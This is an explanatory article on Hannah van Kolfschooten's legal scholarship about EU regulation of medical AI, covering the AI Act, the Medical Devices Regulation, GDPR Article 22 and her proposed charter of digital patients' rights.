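# Hannah van Kolfschooten's proposals for regulating health AI through patients' rights

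## Patients' rights, product-safety law and her criticism of the AI Act, 2021–2025

Hannah van Kolfschooten is a health-law scholar who studies how the European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. She mainly argues that the EU treats medical AI as a product that must be safe before a company may sell it, and gives too few rights to the patients whose diagnosis or treatment depends on it. Most of her criticism concerns the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. She has also drafted alternatives, including a right to refuse automated medical decisions and an EU charter of digital patients' rights.

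She received her doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in March 2025 for her dissertation, *Patients’ rights protection and artificial intelligence in the European Union*. She worked in Amsterdam until December 2025 and is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Basel. She belongs to a ten-member group that advises the World Health Organization's European office on AI in healthcare. Her Women's Media Center biography also lists work as an independent consultant for Health Action International, a non-profit that has campaigned for stricter rules on medical AI.

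### The rights at stake

Patients' rights are human rights as they apply in healthcare, such as informed consent, confidentiality and the right to complain. In Europe national law sets most of them, so their exact content differs from country to country, but the national laws draw on the same treaties and declarations. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients’ Rights*, read three non-binding declarations on patients' rights together and derived five groups of rights that every EU member state recognises. A 2015 mapping of the law in 30 European countries supports her on this point. AI can damage each of the five:

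- Access to healthcare. A diagnostic tool that performs worse for Hispanic and Asian women can leave their illnesses undiagnosed and so keep them from treatment.
- Privacy and confidentiality. An AI system can combine measurements of the body with data from elsewhere into an intimate profile, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not always require the patient's consent for this.
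- Information. If nobody can reconstruct how a system arrived at its result for a particular patient, the doctor cannot explain that result.
- Autonomy, which includes informed consent to treatment. A wrong output from a biased tool can lead a patient to agree to treatment that she does not need.
- Effective remedy. An injured patient may be unable to find out who is legally responsible, or to prove that the AI system caused the injury, as van Kolfschooten told ICT&Health in *US medical AI tools can't simply be transplanted to Europe* (2026).

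Some of these harms can occur even when the tool works as its maker specified. If no doctor can explain an accurate system, for example, the patient is still uninformed. So it matters whether the law regulates the tool or the treatment.

### How a diagnostic tool reaches a hospital

Software for finding lung nodules on CT scans is already on the European market. It is covered by two European Union regulations, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), and the AI Act. Both are product-safety laws. They set conditions that a product must meet before and while it is on sale, and they apply to the companies and institutions that make, sell and use it.

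The MDR covers software only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The nodule detector qualifies. The manufacturer then has to establish which of four risk classes it belongs to, which the European Commission (2025) describes as low (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). Rule 11 of the MDR, which the legal site Lexaris reproduces, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if decisions based on it could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration of health, and to class III if they could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. A nodule detector could therefore be classed well above IIa, because missing a lung tumour can be fatal.

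Software in class IIa or higher needs approval from a notified body, an outside private organisation with authority to certify devices. The notified body reviews the manufacturer's file on safety, clinical performance and risk. If the file passes, the software gets the CE marking and may be sold throughout the EU.

The need for this outside assessment also helps determine whether a medical AI system is high-risk under the AI Act, the strictest class short of a ban. According to joint guidance from the EU's AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member-state representatives, a system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one and a notified body must assess it (MDCG, 2025). Software in classes IIa, IIb and III is therefore high-risk, but most class I software is not.

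High-risk status creates duties for the system's provider and its deployer. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks throughout its life, train and test it on relevant and sufficiently representative data, check those data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, here the hospital. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to qualified staff, ensure that its input data suit the system's purpose, monitor the system's performance, report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs. As adopted, the Act was to apply in full from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed parts of the high-risk rules while keeping medical AI in the high-risk class.

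Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot point out in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)* that a hospital that builds its own AI becomes a provider, and they mention hospitals that trained triage systems on their own patients' data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital's duties depend on the system's risk class. The table in the MDCG guidance places devices made in-house under the MDR's exemption outside the high-risk class, because no notified body assesses them. A self-built nodule detector would then carry fewer duties than a purchased one. An emergency triage system would be harder to exempt, because the Act lists that use as high-risk in its own right.

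The patient has no role and nothing to claim at any step. The 2021 draft's wording illustrates this, since it called the deployer the "user". In a January 2024 statement in the University of Amsterdam's *Hannah van Kolfschooten interviewed by Algorithm Watch* (2024), van Kolfschooten observed that the protected "user" in healthcare is often the insurer, the hospital or the doctor, while the patient is "the one who is put at risk".

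### Why the EU regulates the product

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and its powers over health are unequal. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can circulate in a single market. The AI Act rests on this broad power, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amends the Act, cites it again. Article 168, on public health, is much narrower. It lets the EU set high standards of quality and safety for medical devices, but leaves the organisation and delivery of medical care to the member states. The EU therefore has much more power to decide what a nodule detector must achieve before sale than to decide what a radiologist must tell the patient about it.

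Van Kolfschooten's first published criticism of the draft Act was *Conspicuous by its absence* (van Kolfschooten, 2021), a July 2021 opinion piece for The BMJ. In it, she conceded that the EU has limited powers over healthcare but argued that it must still protect fundamental rights. She pointed to the GDPR, an EU law that gives individuals extensive rights. The comparison is weaker than it may seem, because the GDPR rests on a separate treaty article that gives the EU express power over data protection, and there is no equivalent article for medical treatment. However, a 2011 directive gives patients rights when they seek care in another member state, so the treaties do allow the EU to legislate for patients' rights where these connect to the single market. It is harder to say how far this power extends, and any proposal to put a right against medical AI into EU law has to answer that question.

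### From missing rights to exceptions

The 2021 piece made two complaints that recur in her later work. The first was that the Commission's draft missed some health uses of AI. It classed devices covered by the MDR as high-risk but left healthcare off its list of high-risk sectors, apparently because the Commission assumed that the MDR covered every health use. An app that gives pregnant women AI-generated recommendations, for example, can influence their reproductive health and collects intimate data, but it has no medical purpose as the MDR defines it. The second complaint was that the draft set rules for developers, let companies assess their own compliance in many cases, and gave the people affected no means of defending themselves.

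She developed this into a larger argument in *EU Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Common Market Law Review, 2022). She argued that the general harms of AI, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and opaque decisions, become worse in healthcare and threaten core patients' rights. The EU promotes health AI through its Digital Single Market policy, but it is unclear whether it can provide the patients' rights that should accompany it. This criticism is more serious than pointing out an omission from a list, because amending the list would not solve the problem. If she is right, the EU uses its strong power to spread medical AI across borders but lacks a comparable power to protect patients.

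Van Kolfschooten argues that healthcare needs protections that a law for all sectors cannot give, because patients depend on care, know less than their doctors and are poorly placed to bargain or walk away. In *Health protection is non-negotiable in the AI Act negotiations*, written in August 2022 with Janneke van Oirschot, a researcher at Health Action International, she added that the amount of health data has grown enormously and that such data have a long history of bias. The two asked the European Parliament to class important health uses as high-risk, to require an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and to ban systems that disadvantage people because of their health.

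The final Act met some of this. It classifies several health-related uses as high-risk, including emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance, though not healthcare as a whole. It requires some deployers to assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It also entitles anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions to ask the deployer for an explanation.

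Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot analysed the adopted text of the AI Act in the journal Health Policy in 2024, and much of their criticism concerned exceptions. The right to an explanation does not cover AI medical devices, even though these are used in diagnosis and treatment. The Act also gives patients no right to object when a doctor uses AI to diagnose them. Many health tools outside the MDR's stricter classes, such as wellbeing chatbots or sensors that detect wandering in care homes, face little more than transparency duties, and they expected ineffective or harmful products to spread as a result. They also worried about the exemptions for scientific research and national security.

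They also criticised the fundamental rights assessment. It requires a deployer to list risks and plan how to reduce them, but does not clearly require the deployer to decide whether those risks are acceptable. It binds public bodies and private providers of public services, and because member states organise healthcare differently, a private clinic may be covered in one country but not in another. They proposed that the EU's AI Office and AI Board use guidelines, codes of conduct and standards to specify the assessment and extend it to all healthcare uses. That looks too optimistic, because guidelines can interpret a duty but cannot impose it on deployers whom the legislature left out.

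Her argument has changed little since. Gross, van Kolfschooten and Beck (2025) presented it to doctors in *Why the EU AI Act falls short on preserving what matters in health*, a one-page letter to The BMJ replying to an article on preparing medicine for AI. In January 2026 she addressed radiologists in the journal European Radiology. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *How can radiology protect patients’ rights in era of AI?*, she called the Act too general and said it neither creates nor enforces patients' rights.

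### Bias before and after the sale

Her work on bias gives the most concrete evidence that rules about a product can miss part of the harm. In *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023), van Kolfschooten used older patients as a test case and followed an AI system through three stages.

Bias can enter through the data. Clinical trials often exclude older adults, so a system that learns from trial data may perform worse for them, and faulty medical records or wrong labels add more errors. Bias can also enter when developers build the model. They may use age as a stand-in for a patient's willingness to have breast cancer surgery, or fit one general model to young and old patients even though the same disease appears differently in each group. They may also test the system on the wrong people, for example by testing a device for late-stage Alzheimer's disease on patients who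 have no symptoms yet.

The last stage is use, where even a well-built system can produce unequal care. A doctor might not offer an older patient a digital treatment because he assumes she will not understand it. A hospital may ask patients to enter their data online, although in 2022 almost 36 per cent of EU survey respondents aged 65 to 74 had never used the internet, against about 10 per cent of all respondents over 16. Worse care then feeds into the next generation of data, a loop van Kolfschooten calls the "AI cycle of health inequity".

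She concluded that EU law covers part of the data and modelling stages and largely neglects use. She also found gaps in its coverage of the first two stages. The MDR distinguishes adults, children and infants in clinical evaluation, so a manufacturer can treat patients aged 40 and 85 as one group. It does not oblige manufacturers to disclose the reference answers they used to measure accuracy, and those answers may contain the biases of the radiologists who supplied them. Public summaries of safety and performance exist only for implants and class III devices. The AI Act's rules on data quality improve on this, but they depend on the purpose the manufacturer declares. In her example, a company declares that its system is for white men between 45 and 65 in well-resourced hospitals, which can exclude other patients or leave the doctor to judge whether the system is safe for them.

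Her article examined the 2021 draft, and later developments have addressed some of her criticisms. The MDCG guidance names age, sex, race and ethnicity among the characteristics that training and test data should represent. This is close to the specification she found missing, although the guidance is not binding. The adopted Act also requires hospitals, as deployers, to oversee the system, monitor it and check the input data. None of these duties covers a doctor who never offers the system to an older patient, so her criticism still holds on that point.

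### The Council of Europe's alternative

A human-rights treaty could in principle provide what product law leaves out. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with more members, was negotiating a treaty on AI. In *The Council of Europe’s Artificial Intelligence Convention*, van Kolfschooten (2023) welcomed the draft because it promised enforceable individual rights, a human rights assessment before deployment, and rules covering an AI system's whole life. She was more guarded in a longer article with Carmel Shachar later that year, *The Council of Europe's AI Convention (2023-2024)* (2023). They wrote that the draft made no special provision for healthcare, did not consider whether AI calls for new human rights, and had problems with its definitions. They also saw a risk in the global negotiations and urged the Council of Europe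 not to give up the treaty's wide scope.

That worry proved largely justified. The Council of Europe approved the Convention in May 2024, and Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found from the negotiating documents that the level of protection had fallen during the negotiations. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law complained in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) that the final text leaves out the preservation of health. Later in 2024, van Kolfschooten wrote that the Convention applies "for now" only to the public sector and so generally excludes healthcare in most EU states. This is an overstatement, because Stoyanova describes the treaty as covering both public authorities and private actors, though states have more freedom in how they deal with private actors. Van Kolfschooten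 herself also notes that the EU's Court of Justice reads "public" broadly.

### How much the product duties already do

A defender of the AI Act can argue that duties on makers and hospitals protect patients even when they take no action themselves. A person with a suspected tumour cannot audit an algorithm, and patients' dependence, which van Kolfschooten stresses, is a reason not to make their protection rely on their own initiative. A defender can also argue that national law already provides the rights. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot acknowledge that every member state protects informed consent, which entitles patients to enough information to decide about treatment.

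On bias, the first answer is convincing. A single patient cannot tell that a system misses more tumours in people like her. Only tests on many patients can reveal this, so requiring the provider to run them does more good than giving her a right she would not know when to use. European doctors and hospitals seem to share this view. In March 2026, as ICT&Health reported in *CPME* (2026), two of their umbrella bodies asked the EU to keep the AI Act's rules for medical devices because the MDR alone falls short for systems that learn. Van Kolfschooten agrees. *Medical AI at risk*, her 2026 policy brief with Solaiman, defended the high-risk duties as safeguards for patients, and in August 2026 she told ICT&Health that the Act is "a strong framework" for managing AI risks among developers and deployers.

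But the product duties have weaknesses too. They depend on the bodies that check compliance, and in 2022 EU health ministers voiced concern about the limited capacity of notified bodies, to which the AI Act gives more work. No one can yet measure what the duties achieve for patients, because the Act's full regime for medical devices does not yet apply. In *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, Solaiman and Malik (2024) reached a harsher conclusion than van Kolfschooten's recent one. They argued that the Act fails to protect patients at the outset, that liability law applies only after harm has occurred, and that power over treatment may shift to private companies. In 2025, the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* announced a commentary in which other scholars made a similar case.

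National law is a weaker answer, because a general right to information does not settle what a doctor must disclose about AI. Solaiman and Malik report that US case law suggests doctors will generally not be liable for failing to tell patients that they considered an AI recommendation, and that the position in the EU is unclear. Certifying the software would not prevent the patchwork van Kolfschooten describes. If courts in one member state require disclosure and courts in another do not, two patients examined with the same software will have different rights.

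Her argument therefore holds in a narrower form than she gave it in 2021. It no longer supports the claim that the EU leaves patients without protection from medical AI, but it does support the claim that this protection depends on the diligence of companies, assessors and hospitals, and that when these fail, what patients can demand depends mostly on where they live. The 2023 and 2024 articles rely on legal texts and studies of biased systems, and give no figures for how many patients national law has left without an explanation or a remedy.

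## The right to refuse, contest and be compensated for automated medical decisions, 2024–2026

In 2020 the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed that patients should have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning and have a physician do the work instead. They argued that doctors help patients form and act on their own values, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that a patient may reasonably worry about how AI in healthcare will affect society. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they justified the right to refuse mainly as a political right that lets citizens act on such worries.

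Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, found no right to refuse automated medical decisions in European law. The right to physical integrity comes closest, because it lets a patient refuse an operation by an autonomous robot. But it does not entitle her to a human surgeon instead, so if she refuses and no other treatment exists, she goes without. She also cannot refuse a system she has not been told about. Holm (2024) therefore began a list of patients' rights with the right to know that AI was involved, and how.

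The AI Act does not fill the gap. Van Kolfschooten calls Article 86, on explanations, the Act's only individual right and says it explicitly excludes medical devices. The text of the 2024 Act differs on both points. Article 85 also gives people the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, although it guarantees no particular result. Article 86 does not mention medical devices. It covers only decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and most AI medical devices are classified as high-risk under a different provision. Diagnostic tools are therefore excluded in practice, as she says, but a patient whom an emergency triage system ranks low could ask for an explanation because Annex III lists triage. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) interprets the duty to explain as covering high-risk medical AI in general, which the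 Act's text does not support.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by legislation and explicit consent, but the conditions are stricter for health data. Hospitals usually process health data on the ground that they need it to provide care. That ground is not enough under Article 22, so a hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Where Article 22 applies and no such law exists, a patient can refuse the automated decision by withholding consent.

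### A skin-cancer classifier under Article 22

Van Kolfschooten's term "automated medical decision-making" covers three levels of automation:

- Assisting AI makes a suggestion that the health professional may follow or ignore. One example is a classifier that labels a photographed skin lesion benign or malignant, and another is a tool that recommends a breast cancer therapy.
- Partially automated systems take the decision but ask for human input in some cases. A diagnostic system may sort images into positive and negative and show a doctor only the borderline ones.
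- Fully automated systems act without human involvement. Her examples are AI insulin pumps, autonomous surgical robots and software that matches a tumour's molecular profile to a drug. She adds that full automation is not yet entirely possible.

Van Kolfschooten's levels of automation are imprecise. She counts a heart monitor that alerts a cardiologist as partially automated, although the cardiologist still decides how to respond. An oncologist would normally still prescribe the drug that the matching software selects. A tool's level is therefore not enough to establish whether Article 22 applies, and each tool has to be checked against the article's three conditions.

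She interprets these conditions using the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan and gave the lender a negative assessment, and the lender turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

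A skin-cancer classifier's label "malignant" could count as the required decision, even if a dermatologist signs the diagnosis, because the Court counted a probability as a decision.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. European data protection authorities hold that human involvement exempts a decision from Article 22 only if it is meaningful, which requires someone with the competence and authority to change the result. A dermatologist has both, but van Kolfschooten cites growing evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own, and a dermatologist who always accepts the label adds little to the decision. She finds SCHUFA unhelpful on this point because the Court simply noted that the scoring was automated profiling.

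Finally, the decision must significantly affect the person. A cancer diagnosis does, but the label has this effect only if the dermatologist acts on it. In SCHUFA, the national court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. Verfassungsblog (2023) concluded that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. There is no equivalent finding for dermatologists, and van Kolfschooten acknowledges that health professionals do not necessarily follow AI advice blindly.

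The answer therefore depends on how much weight the doctor gives the AI, which she expects courts to determine case by case. The most useful evidence would be how often the hospital's doctors overrule the tool, a figure the hospital could collect but a patient could not. The comparison with credit scoring is also imperfect. The Court wanted to close a loophole in which the agency made no decision and the bank could not explain the score. That loophole is smaller for a hospital because it runs the classifier itself and is responsible for the diagnosis, although it may know as little as the bank about how the software works.

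Article 22 applies most clearly to a device like an AI insulin pump. The pump combines glucose readings with data such as physical activity and location, learns the wearer's habits, and delivers a dose without human approval, with an immediate effect on the body. But a right to refuse adds the least in this case, because a patient who wears such a pump has probably agreed to it already.

SCHUFA also helps patients because the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A data protection authority could therefore act against a hospital without waiting for a patient to discover that software had made her diagnosis.

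### Four safeguards and their weaknesses

If Article 22 applies, patients gain several protections, and van Kolfschooten doubts each of them.

Explicit consent in data protection law serves a different purpose from the informed consent that patients give to treatment. Health law requires a doctor to discuss the risks, benefits and alternatives with the individual patient so that she can decide what happens to her body. In data protection law, consent is one of several grounds for using data. The GDPR requires it to be free and informed, but does not require the hospital to offer another treatment. Van Kolfschooten thinks patients can rarely give such consent, because they depend on their doctors and cannot absorb the details of a system that weighs thousands of variables. This criticism can also help the patient, because if she has no real choice, her consent may be invalid, and the hospital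 then has to give her a choice or find a law that authorises the tool.

The right to human intervention entitles the patient to have a person review the automated result. In theory, a doctor could correct for known biases, such as a system's failure to account for the different symptoms of cardiac arrest in women, and could show some empathy. But in studies van Kolfschooten cites, clinicians struggled to recognise systematically biased models even when they saw explanations of the output, and radiologists at every level of experience showed automation bias when reading mammograms with AI support. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to overrule it, or hesitate to do so for fear of a lawsuit. She accepts that training and testing in realistic settings can reduce these problems, especially for diagnostic tools.

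The evidence on automation bias complicates her argument. It helps to show that the dermatologist's involvement is not meaningful, which brings the classifier under Article 22, but the remedy is a review by another doctor, who may have the same bias. The right may also come too late, because it concerns the final decision, and by then the robot may have made its incision or the pump delivered its dose. Ankolekar points to a related paradox, in which a clinician's oversight takes the decision out of Article 22 and so weakens the patient's claim to an explanation.

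Patients may also express their point of view and contest the decision, but the GDPR does not oblige anyone to act on what they say. Van Kolfschooten notes that a hospital might even handle the dispute automatically. The greater obstacle is that patients can hardly contest a result without knowing how the system reached it.

When she wrote, scholars still disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. She concluded that, without a settled interpretation, the right would add little to informed consent, whose content the courts have already worked out.

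### The 2025 ruling on explanations

The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the assessment company would not explain it properly. The Court held that people subject to automated decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in terms the person can understand. A company cannot meet this duty just by handing over an algorithm, and it must explain the decision even if the system is complex.

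If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. This matters in medicine, where developers can use secrecy to conceal how they built a system and what data they trained it on. Van Kessel, Schmidt and colleagues, including van Kolfschooten, found in *Artificial intelligence, intellectual property, and human rights* (2025) that European law leaves courts wide discretion over exceptions to trade secret protection.

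The ruling addresses the legal uncertainty she complained about, but it applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22. It may also be hard to apply in a clinic. The Court suggested that a company could explain a credit profile by telling the person how different data would have changed the result. This is useful to a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have been enough, but it would not help a patient to hear which pixels would have had to differ for a model to classify her lesion as benign. Ankolekar notes that heat maps show which part of an image a model weighted most heavily, but not what it detected there.

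### Her proposed reading, and the plan to reword Article 22

Van Kolfschooten proposes a "health-conformant reading" of Article 22, in which courts and authorities would interpret it in light of the values behind patients' rights, such as autonomy and dignity. This reading would attach conditions and safeguards to automated medical decisions, but she says explicitly that it would not be a blanket ban. She hopes it will eventually lead to a separate EU-wide patients' right.

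Van Kolfschooten prefers the GDPR as a starting point because it is largely the same in every member state, data protection authorities enforce it, and hospitals have data protection officers whom patients can approach. It also requires organisations to build protections into their systems. An insulin pump, for example, could record the reasons for each dose and let the wearer ask for more information.

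Van Kolfschooten's proposal gives more detail on the values that should guide interpretation of Article 22 than on the results. Her article sets no threshold for how heavily a doctor must rely on a tool before Article 22 applies. Her criticisms suggest that consent should require a real alternative and that human review should come before any irreversible step. A court could require earlier review by interpreting what counts as a suitable safeguard. Requiring a real alternative is harder, because a duty to keep human-only care available concerns the organisation of healthcare, which the EU treaties leave to member states.

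In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a bill separate from its changes to the AI Act. The new Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The rewording would make it harder to read the article as a prohibition in principle. Patients would lose less than borrowers, because the stricter conditions for health data would remain. The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow.

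### Compensation

None of these rights entitles a patient to compensation if the classifier missed her melanoma. If she sues the hospital, she generally has to prove fault by showing that a careful dermatologist would not have trusted a certified tool. She must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. If she sues the manufacturer, a single missed cancer is weak evidence of a defect, because even a classifier that performs as specified misses some cancers.

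The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped with some fault-based claims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. Solaiman and Malik had already doubted that this directive and the revised rules on product liability would make up for the AI Act's weaknesses.

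The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, remains in force, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

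This is a real but limited improvement for patients. The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still govern software that hospitals already use. It compensates death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not discrimination or loss of privacy alone. National fault law still governs cases where a doctor carelessly follows a wrong output or ignores a correct one. The withdrawn directive would not have changed this, because it was not meant to cover harm from human decisions that AI had only advised on. The GDPR offers compensation for damage, including distress, caused by breaches of its rules, but a claim under Article 22 again depends on whether the article covers the tool.

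### What refusal could cost the patient

Van Kolfschooten's article does not weigh the right to refuse against trial evidence on what patients might lose by refusing AI, and some of the best evidence came later. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the results of a Swedish randomised trial of mammography screening, with about 106,000 women, in The Lancet. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. On these figures, if 100 women with breast cancer refused AI, screening would miss about seven cancers that it would otherwise have found. The benefit for their later health is less certain, because cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI but the difference was not statistically significant.

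Adults may refuse treatment that would save their lives, and they may also refuse a better screening method, provided the hospital tells them what they are giving up.

A duty to provide the alternative is harder to justify. A woman who refuses AI gets the 73.8 per cent only if the hospital still has two radiologists to read her scan. Interim results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, and a hospital that kept both methods would lose part of that saving. If its radiologists also lost practice at reading without AI, the alternative would get worse over time. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), writing about language models in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish a patient's strong claim to keep a technology out of her care from her weaker claim to have the hospital maintain a parallel service. An early reply to Ploug and Holm, *Should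 we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), likewise accepted the right to refuse but would limit it where it costs too much or deprives other patients of adequate care.

Ploug and Holm themselves recognised that patients who refuse AI also give up its benefits, and in 2023 they added a right to a second opinion, which another independent AI system could provide. This looks more practical for the skin-cancer classifier, although two systems trained on similar images may make the same mistake. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports that Ploug and his co-authors called for rights to a second opinion, to an explanation, and to give or withdraw consent in a 2025 commentary.

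A trial's average result also doesn't show how refusal would affect each patient. Van Kolfschooten notes that skin-cancer tools may perform worse for Black patients, who are underrepresented in the training data. For such a patient, refusing the tool may be safer, but she can judge this only if the hospital tells her how well the tool works on skin like hers.

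## The charter of digital patients' rights and the impact assessment for care providers, 2024–2026

Van Kolfschooten's proposed EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights contains nineteen rights, including the separate EU-wide right to refuse automated medical decisions that she hopes for. She posted the proposal as a preprint in November 2024, and the journal Digital Society published it in April 2025 with the same abstract. The charter is her own proposal, not an EU initiative, although *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a paper on lessons from Singapore, describes it as something "being done in the EU".

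Fourteen of the rights in the charter already exist in national or international law. Van Kolfschooten sorts them into the five groups that every member state recognises and adds five new rights.

| Group | Existing rights | New rights |
|---|---|---|
| Access to healthcare | Available, accessible, acceptable and good-quality care; non-discrimination | Access to new healthcare technologies |
| Privacy and confidentiality | Privacy; medical confidentiality; protection of medical data | Mental privacy |
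| Information | Information on one's health; information on treatment options; the right not to know | Digital health literacy |
| Autonomy | Informed consent; physical integrity; mental integrity | Meaningful human contact; refusal of automated medical decisions |
| Effective remedy | Information after treatment; access to complaint systems; compensation | None |

The last row is surprising because van Kolfschooten told ICT&Health in August 2026 that effective remedy is among the patients' rights most at risk in hospitals. The charter restates the rights to complain and to receive compensation but does nothing to help patients prove what caused their injury.

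She took the five new rights from existing proposals on digital rights and neurotechnology. She chose them because they respond to common threats, rest on important social values and could win consensus in the EU, though she offers no evidence of this. Her examples of new rights differ in *Wie beschermt de patiënt bij AI-gestuurde zorg?*, a 2025 MemoRad article for Dutch radiologists, where they are the explainability of algorithms, human intervention in AI-supported decisions, and protection from automated discrimination.

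### The five new rights

The right to refuse automated medical decisions would let a patient, "under certain circumstances", decline a procedure that AI decides or helps to decide and receive a less automated alternative. Van Kolfschooten does not define the circumstances. She bases the right on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (the right to private life), Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment. The proposed right is much wider than Article 22 because it also covers AI that only assists a clinician, such as a classifier used by a dermatologist. It would also entitle patients to the alternative treatment, which current law does not guarantee.

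The right to meaningful human contact comes from the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch organisation that studies technology and society. Van Kolfschooten bases it on human dignity and private life. The worry is that robots and other technology will replace the human contact that vulnerable people depend on and leave them lonelier. She sets no minimum amount of contact. A court could more easily apply a specific rule, such as one that bars a care home from reducing staff visits because it has installed sensors.

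Mental privacy means control over one's own brain data. Van Kolfschooten bases this right on the rights to private life and data protection, and argues that the law does not currently treat brain information in itself as personal data. That is doubtful, because the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. She also cites the GDPR's article on sensitive data as a basis for the new right, which would make little sense if the GDPR did not apply. Her lecture slides *The EU regulatory framework on medical AI tools* (2024) describe a system at the university hospital in Utrecht that uses brain recordings to predict which premature babies will develop an intellectual disability. A recording in a baby's medical file is already health data. A right to mental privacy would add more if it limited what a hospital may infer from such recordings.

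Digital health literacy is the knowledge and skill to understand explanations of digital health tools and use them. Van Kolfschooten derives it from informed consent and the right to health, among others, and treats it as a collective right owed to patients as a group. She insists that patients should not have to acquire these skills alone. To show its importance, she cites a description of digital literacy as a "super social determinant of health", but the evidence is weaker than this phrase suggests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that researchers who made a similar suggestion acknowledged that its empirical validity was still an open question. The same paper cites a review of medical imaging in which many patients did not know that AI was part of their care, so someone would first need to tell them.

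The right to access new healthcare technologies rests mainly on the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, in Article 15 of the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. It would entitle a patient to benefit from technologies generally available to the population, but not to a particular tool. This individual entitlement adds little, because van Kolfschooten also cites case law of the European Court of Human Rights for the principle that patients have a right to generally available care. The right's collective part could add more, for example by bringing a technology into everyone's basic insurance, though the EU treaties leave such spending decisions to member states.

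### From a recommendation to a regulation

Van Kolfschooten wants the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, to adopt the charter first as a Recommendation. A Recommendation would not bind member states, but it would set standards that the EU expects them to follow. Later the EU could turn the charter into a Regulation, which is binding and applies directly in every member state. She rejects a change to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights because every member state would have to agree. She also rejects a Directive because governments could implement it differently, which could increase the fragmentation she wants to reduce.

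She acknowledges that a Council Recommendation would lack the democratic backing of the European Parliament. Her alternative is a declaration signed by several EU institutions, which would not be binding either. In 2022 she and Sofia Palmieri expected the EU's planned declaration on digital rights to have little direct legal effect on patients but considerable political influence, according to the University of Amsterdam's *A health-oriented approach to the Declaration on European Digital Rights and Principles* (2022).

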